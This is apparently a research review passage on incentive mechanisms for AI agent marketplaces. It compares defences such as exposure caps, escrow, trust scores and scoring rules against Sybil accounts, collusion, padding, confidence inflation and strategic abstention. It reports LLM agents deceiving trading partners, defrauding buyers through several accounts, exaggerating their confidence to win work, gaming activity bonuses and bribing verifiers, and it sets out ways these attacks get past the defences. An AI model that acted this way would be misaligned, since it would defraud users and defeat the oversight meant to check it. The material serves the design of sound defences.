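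Della Penna also finds that shared evaluations work poorly in large groups. Suppose 21 advisers report on the same yes-or-no fact and each is right 70% of the time. If their pay depends on the group's decision, one adviser's lie rarely changes that decision, and his formula limits the reward for honesty to about 3% of the payment range. Paying each adviser for agreeing with the majority of the others raises this to 37%. But that is a form of peer prediction, and it fails if one principal controls several of the other accounts.

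The proposal is purely theoretical. Tests can detect leakage, but they can't establish that it is below a given level when evaluations can take many forms. Della Penna suggests borrowing from differential privacy, which adds randomness to limit how much one person's data can affect a result. This could limit how much an agent's report affects its evaluation, but it would also reduce the reward for good advice.

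### Capping an agent's exposure

An operator can also limit how much business an agent may take on, so that less is at stake if deterrence fails. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) bases this limit on audits of how reliably an agent follows constraints and rejects invented claims, and how it responds to pressure in ethical dilemmas. The lowest of the three scores sets the agent's permission tier, and each tier caps the total penalties attached to the agent's current contracts. If the cap is 100 credits and an agent's contracts carry penalties of 60 and 30, it can accept another contract only if its penalty is at most 10.

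An agent's certification score decays exponentially with time. At a decay rate of 5% per month, an agent that scored 0.8 would drop out of a tier requiring 0.6 after just under six months. Random audits become more likely the longer an agent has gone without one, and an agent that fails moves to a lower tier immediately. Registration records a fingerprint of the model, so changing its weights cancels the certificate. A principal could still change the agent's instructions without changing the weights.

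Baxi proves that no agent can exceed its ceiling, which follows directly from the rules. But the ceiling counts contract penalties, and a client's loss may be much larger. The ceiling also applies to each account separately, so a principal with ten accounts running the same certified model, each with a ceiling of 100 credits, can take on 1,000 credits of exposure.

The economy can become less safe as it grows, contrary to another theorem, which defines safety as average robustness weighted by exposure. An economy with one agent of robustness 0.9 and an exposure of 100 credits has a safety of 0.9. If an agent with robustness 0.5 joins and takes on 20 credits, safety falls to 0.83.

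Under the collusion proposition, a chain of agents that delegate work to one another may take only those jobs that its lowest-tier member could take alone, so agents with different weaknesses can't gain a higher tier by combining their strengths. Baxi's further claim that a cartel can't exceed the tier of its weakest member is too strong, because the cartel can give a job to its strongest member and leave the others out of the chain. The proposition also covers only recorded delegation, so it wouldn't stop a certified agent from secretly passing work to an uncertified one.

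The proposition does not cover colluding verifiers. In the earlier example of a worker that bribes its verifier to approve filler, both agents could hold the highest tier and delegate nothing, so the attack would satisfy every condition of the proposition. Baxi limits the opportunity for this attack by allowing only contracts whose conditions a machine can check. Outsiders who can repeat the check can expose a false approval, but they need a reason to do so.

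The evaluators that certify agents could also collude and raise an agent's ceiling in return for a bribe. Baxi assumes that evaluators are independent and requires at least three different models, whose overall agreement must be neither too low nor too high. This check could expose evaluators that always agree, but it would probably miss a group that judges most agents independently but passes the one that pays them. Baxi has not tested the system in a simulation or a real market, and leaves open whether deposits, escrow or reputation should enforce the ceilings.

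## Tests of several attacks at once, and defences that open new attacks

No published experiment seems to test one payout rule against Sybil identities, collusion, verbosity inflation, confidence manipulation and strategic abstention together. Most tests cover one of these attacks, or several versions of one. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026), for example, studies malicious evaluators that use different strategies. Some proofs cover several attacks. The proof for *Prrr* covers Sybils, collusion among reporters, and collusion between reporters and the validator who accepts their reports, but it applies only to payments for reporting data to a blockchain. A few larger projects put several threats into one agent economy.

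### SYLVA

*SYLVA* (Zhao, 2026), a design for a market where agents work in chains, comes closest to a combined test. It lists a different set of five attacks, which doesn't include padding or strategic abstention: sellers invent plausible answers, middlemen resell other agents' work at a markup, Sybil accounts trade with one another, planners sabotage the agents they instruct, and routers take bribes to favour certain sellers.

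In the test market, agents settle an invoice in four steps, using private tax and tariff rules that differ between eight jurisdictions. The buyer puts money in escrow, each seller puts up a deposit, and a router picks a seller for each step. A seller that doesn't know the local rules can decline without penalty and collect 5% of the normal fee. The verifier repeats a random 5% to 10% of steps. If the buyer rejects the finished invoice, at least three other sellers redo the disputed steps from the same recorded inputs, and only the seller that got its step wrong loses money.

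Zhao first ran a simulation with 64 simple programs as the agents. A quarter of them invented figures, which passed the basic checks 60% of the time. By the end, the market got 82.1% of invoices right, compared with 25.8% for one general agent working alone and 20.6% for a market with fixed matching. Then a DeepSeek language model played 32 agents, and the market scored 98.3%, the lone agent 0% and the market with fixed matching 45.6%. The lone agent's score is of little use as a comparison, because that agent had no access to the private rules that determined the right answer.

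Removing one defence at a time is more informative. Each cell gives the simulation first and the language-model test second:

| Version | Invoices right | Honest specialists wrongly penalised | Invoices until inventing sellers had at most 5% of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83.4%, 96.7% | 2.0%, 2.0% | 172, 60 |
| Declining penalised like failure | 77.6%, 98.3% | 1.8%, 9.4% | 492, 113 |
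| All four agents blamed for a failed invoice | 13.7%, 96.1% | 21.7%, 13.3% | 260, 113 |
| No random checks | 73.8%, 96.7% | 2.0%, 2.0% | 384, 67 |

A test with weak competitors can hide a serious fault in a payout rule. Blaming everybody ruined the simulated market but barely affected the one in the language-model test. In the simulation, general agents got each step right 72% of the time, so specialists blamed for other agents' mistakes soon ranked below them and lost their work. In the language-model test, the general agents never had the right rules, so the specialists kept their work despite the false blame.

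Zhao also flooded the simulated market with 120 resellers, all with 4.9-star ratings, and 12 Sybils. The original sellers' share of revenue fell to almost nothing when sellers were ranked by stars, but was 86.2% under SYLVA. SYLVA ignores stars, so the fake ratings could not have worked against it. However, it does learn from jobs that buyers accept, so if many buyers share a router, a principal could use fake buyers to accept its own sellers' work. To make such self-dealing cost money, Zhao's design destroys part of every payment. The simulation destroyed 20% of the standard fee, but the version on a blockchain test network destroys only 1%, and a 5% commission did not deter the seller on Agoragentic that bought from itself.

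The attackers all followed fixed rules, and Zhao mostly tested the threats separately. The planner meant to represent sabotage was only careless, making mistakes 35% of the time, and no router took bribes. In both tests, the program that redid disputed steps could consult the expected results. On the test network, real accounts had to agree among themselves, but Zhao ran only 19 transactions there, one of which took a seller's deposit.

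### Ev-Trust

*Ev-Trust* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relies on providers' future income instead of deposits. A provider can do good work, do poor work cheaply, commit fraud or refuse the job. Clients pay more to providers they trust, basing that trust on their own experience and the opinions of their neighbours.

After each job, the client scores how well the reply fits the request ($S$, from 0 to 1) and how far it departs from the provider's usual replies ($D$). A sudden departure may mean that a reliable provider has started to cheat. With $a = 1-e^{-kS}$ and $d = e^{-\lambda D}$, where $k$ and $\lambda$ set the sensitivity, direct trust $T$ becomes

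$$T_{\text{new}} = \frac{a\,d\,T}{a\,d\,T + (1-a)(1-d)(1-T)}$$

Suppose both sensitivities are 2, trust starts at 0.5 and the reply gets a high fit score of 0.9. If the reply resembles the provider's earlier ones ($D = 0.2$), trust rises to 0.91. If it doesn't ($D = 1$), trust falls to 0.44, although the work was just as good. This penalty can fall on an honest provider that takes on an unusual job, but not on a fraud that always behaves the same way.

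A reply that breaks an explicit requirement, such as a numerical limit, has a fit of zero. Taken literally, the formula then sets direct trust to zero, and no later job can raise it. The provider would do better to open a new account, so such a harsh penalty encourages whitewashing.

A later version of *Ev-Trust* measures departures relative to a provider's normal variation, which should reduce false alarms. It reports 100-round simulations in which at least 100 language-model agents of seven behavioural types answered factual questions. Ev-Trust reduced the participation of malicious agents by about 60% and the rate of fraud by about 50% compared with other trust systems, including one that passes trust along chains of recommendations. Trust scores still separated the types of agent under a 30% adversarial mutation, a disturbance in which agents turn hostile.

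These agents adapt by moving towards profitable strategies, but in the published model they choose only from the four options above, which don't include opening extra accounts or forming a ring. The headline results show what happened to malicious agents, but not how much honest ones lost.

### DAO-Agent

The threat model of DAO-Agent, which pays a team by Shapley value, includes agents that alter their output after seeing other agents' work, collude, or withhold effort. Each agent publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its output, which commits the agent to that output. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the payments follow from the recorded values, without revealing the agents' work.

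*DAO-Agent* argues that honesty is every agent's best strategy because the system would detect a changed output or a false calculation. But an agent can cheat before it commits, by copying or doing very little. In the earlier example of two agents with the same finding, one raised its Shapley payment from 50 credits to 66.7 by submitting the finding twice, and a zero-knowledge proof would certify that payment as correct.

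The argument against collusion is also weak. The paper bounds the gain for a coalition of $|K|$ agents out of $n$ at $|K|/n$ of the total value plus a further term. If three of ten agents collude over a result worth 100 credits, the bound is at least 30 credits, as much as the three would earn honestly if all ten contributed equally. According to the proof, collusion only redistributes a fixed total, but the coalition's gain would still come from the honest agents.

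In the main experiment, agents trade cryptocurrency together, with a reported saving of up to 99.9% in verification costs. The experiment does not measure attacks or honest agents' losses, so the only evidence on security is proof sketches.

### Trolls in a barter market

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, measured honest agents' losses directly. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produce one of three goods and benefit only from the other two, so they have to trade. An agent can also take its partner's goods and deliver nothing. After 50 rounds, trolls that always do this began to join, and by round 151 there were 16 of them. The table gives the average honest agent's earnings in points:

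| Rule added to the market | Rounds 1–50, no trolls | Rounds 151–200, 16 trolls | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut ties with bad partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Central regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
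| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Some defences did more harm than the attack. With no added rule, trolls reduced earnings from 318 points to 283. With the complaints system, honest agents earned 206 points even without any trolls. Agents lost 1 point for filing a complaint and another 2 if it was invalid, and Ng and Shen think these penalties discouraged honest agents from using the system. Contracts reduced the number of trades from 12,563 to 2,717 because agents saw the penalty clause as a risk and often refused to sign.

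The mediator did best because it charged nothing and carried out both halves of a trade, so neither side could cheat. It resembles escrow with a perfect verifier, since the simulation always accurately tracks what each agent has delivered, but a market for legal opinions would have no such mediator.

Ng and Shen then attacked the mediator with trolls that also ran on DeepSeek-V3, and improved the trolls' instructions over six versions. The most effective trolls made offers they never honoured and told agents that their partners were saving better deals for someone else. They cited real trades as evidence, so agents could check that the trades had happened but couldn't check the accusation. These trolls reduced honest agents' earnings by 13.3%, to 1,350 points.

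The researchers therefore adapted the attack between runs, which none of the other tests did, but only against the mediator. They ran each condition only once, and the first version of the hostile instructions raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, so chance may account for much of the 13.3% loss and some of the smaller gaps in the table.

### One principal with many shops

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tests one principal that runs several seller accounts. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and the principal controls none, three, six or nine of the sellers. The principal describes poor cars as good ones, in a different style for each account. When an account's share of positive reviews falls below 0.3, the principal replaces it with a new account that starts at 0.8.

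Language models played both buyers and sellers. The principal took less than 5% of revenue with three fake sellers and 10% to 17%, depending on the buyers' model, with nine. The number of bids fell from about 10 per round to 6 with nine fake sellers. Buyers suffered both from the fraud and from having fewer cars worth buying. Each fake seller replaced an honest one, so the three honest sellers that remained probably earned more each than the nine had before. The experiment is therefore better evidence about buyers' losses than about honest sellers' losses.

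Karten and colleagues also told buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller reputation. With six fake sellers, this instruction cut the principal's revenue share by about 30%, and buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. The researchers then trained a small model to detect the fraud, adding more fake sellers as it improved but keeping the same rule for replacing accounts. A principal that adapted this rule might retire an account before its reputation had fallen so far.

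### How one defence can invite another attack

Most of these tests add a defence and measure the attack it was meant to stop. However, agents respond to the whole payout rule, so a defence may shift them to a different attack.

SYLVA shows how fixing one problem can create another, several times in a row. Penalties for wrong answers make agents decline tasks they might have got right, and penalising refusals as well makes them guess. Zhao therefore lets agents decline freely and pays them a little for it. A principal could then register agents that decline everything, so the blockchain version stops paying an account that declines more than 40% of its jobs. Each account gets three jobs before this limit applies, which gives the principal a reason to keep opening new accounts. This would hardly be worthwhile at 0.001 tokens per refusal, but it could be in a market with larger fees. The limit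 also affects honest specialists. An agent that knows the rules of only two out of eight jurisdictions would decline 75% of randomly assigned invoices.

Bonuses for coverage encourage guessing. In the earlier example with a penalty of 2 credits, an agent should attempt a task only if its chance of success is above two thirds. A bonus of 1 credit per attempt lowers that threshold to one third, and a bonus of 2 credits makes every task worth attempting. Rewards for activity have a similar effect in training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes agents that earn a bonus for dividing work among helpers and so create helpers that do nothing useful.

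A cap per account encourages Sybil identities. A principal can multiply Baxi's limits on exposure, for example, by running more accounts. The cap also gives honest agents a reason to open extra accounts. If each account may earn 20 credits a round, an agent with 60 credits' worth of honest work needs three accounts to earn them all. Once many honest principals have several accounts, a common funder is weaker evidence of a Sybil attack.

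An operator might discourage agents from splitting their work across accounts by making rewards rise faster than work, but this encourages them to merge accounts. Under the conditions of Chen and colleagues' theorem, only proportional payment deters both. Suppose ten agents do one unit of work each and share 100 credits in proportion to the square of their work. Each gets 10 credits. If three of them submit everything through one account, that account gets 56.25 credits instead of their combined 30, and the other seven agents drop to 6.25 each. Colluding agents can still pool their money when they are paid per unit of work. *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks* (2007) points out that they can lend one another money through fake purchases, so that none of them runs out.

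Identities that are easy to create can also make collusion harder. Bidders who form a ring to keep an auction price low have to share the gain, and a member with several identities can claim several shares. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that no such ring can be both efficient and Sybil-resistant. An operator that checks every bidder's identity to prevent Sybil attacks might therefore make collusion easier.

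Limits on claim length lead to claim splitting. If a claim can have at most 200 words, an agent has to split a long finding into several claims, and an operator that pays per claim will pay several times for the same finding. A tight limit can also stop evidence from reaching the verifier, as the message limit did in the game where agents learned to accept unchecked work.

High deposits shut out newcomers, which can help colluders. Suppose 20 of 100 verifiers are colluding and the operator draws panels of five. The colluders have a majority on about 5% of panels. If a larger deposit makes 60 honest verifiers leave while the colluders stay because they expect bribes, the colluders make up 20 of the remaining 40 and have a majority on half of the panels. The operator's formula for the deposit does not account for this, because it treats the probability of detection as fixed. A secret agreement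 is also easier to arrange among fewer parties.

If a penalty goes to the victim, buyers can profit from false disputes. In SYLVA's blockchain version, a seller that loses a dispute pays the buyer 0.5 tokens, or 25 times the price of a step. A buyer that secretly controlled the three accounts redoing the work could reject a good invoice, have them agree on a different answer and keep more than 0.4 tokens after paying for the four steps. Zhao requires the accounts to be independent and to have deposits, but separate deposits don't prove that the accounts have different owners. Honest accounts can also be wrong, and Zhao notes that after a rule change, the first seller to update may lose a dispute to three that haven't.

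Rewards for reporting collusion have the same weakness. *Breaking the Secret* tested deposits and protected reporting with three language models and found almost no collusion in most settings. Agents stayed silent if the system did not protect them from retaliation. Agents must put up a deposit to file a report, because otherwise malicious agents could accuse honest ones for free. But the deposit may keep an honest agent that can't afford it from reporting.

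In simulations for *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), models with a narrow tendency to misbehave learned to misuse the enforcement system, although nobody had trained them to. The most robust version of the system combined evidence from several rounds and increased the reputation penalty for repeated offences. These changes should make false accusations harder, but they also give an offender more reason to start again under a new name.

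Defences that steady prices can also keep them well above cost. In a separate Agent Bazaar experiment, five competing firms running on Gemini 3 Flash undercut one another until 87% went bankrupt. When all five were told to keep prices above cost, only 7% did. In the stable markets, customers paid between 1.45 and 2.69 times the firms' unit cost. Firms that hold their prices whatever their rivals do are not enforcing a cartel in Tran and Yu's sense, but the effect on customers may be the same.

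### Attacks and defences compared

In the table below, "tested" means somebody ran the defence against the attack, or a close version of it, in an experiment or simulation, whether or not the defence worked well. "Argued only" means the only support is a proof, a calculation or informal reasoning. "Made worse" means at least one form of the defence creates a new reason or opportunity for the attack. A dash marks a pair with no known test or specific argument. Strategic abstention includes withheld effort.

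| Defence | Sybil identities | Collusion | Verbosity inflation | Confidence manipulation | Strategic abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and deposits | Argued only | Tested | — | — | Made worse |
| Limits based on trust flow | Tested | Argued only | — | — | — |
| Caps per account | Made worse | Argued only | — | — | — |
| Approval only with complete evidence | — | Tested | — | — | — |
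| Pay for marginal contribution | Made worse | Made worse | Argued only | — | Argued only |
| Proper scoring rules | Made worse | Made worse | — | Tested | Made worse |
| Limits, charges and corrections for length | Made worse | Made worse | Tested | — | Made worse |
| Pay for declining | Made worse | — | — | Argued only | Made worse |

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* tests scoring rules in a setting where an agent's stated confidence also affects whether it gets the work. Its payments cancel the benefit an agent gets from being selected, to the extent that the platform controls that benefit, and the operator audits answers without regard to stated confidence. Language models consistently exaggerated their confidence when doing so won them work. Once they had a tool to calculate what each confidence report would earn, they exaggerated much less under the new payments, and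 also under a simpler scoring rule. The mechanism does not address collusion, and the operator may have to pay out more than it takes in.

Proper scoring rules make three other attacks worse: collecting free payments with uninformed accounts, arbitraging between agents that disagree, and failing deliberately. There are separate fixes for each, but nobody seems to have tested them together.

Most of the "made worse" entries are based on calculations. An exception is the length correction that Dubois and colleagues tested, which rewarded a model for giving very short answers to questions it would otherwise have answered badly.
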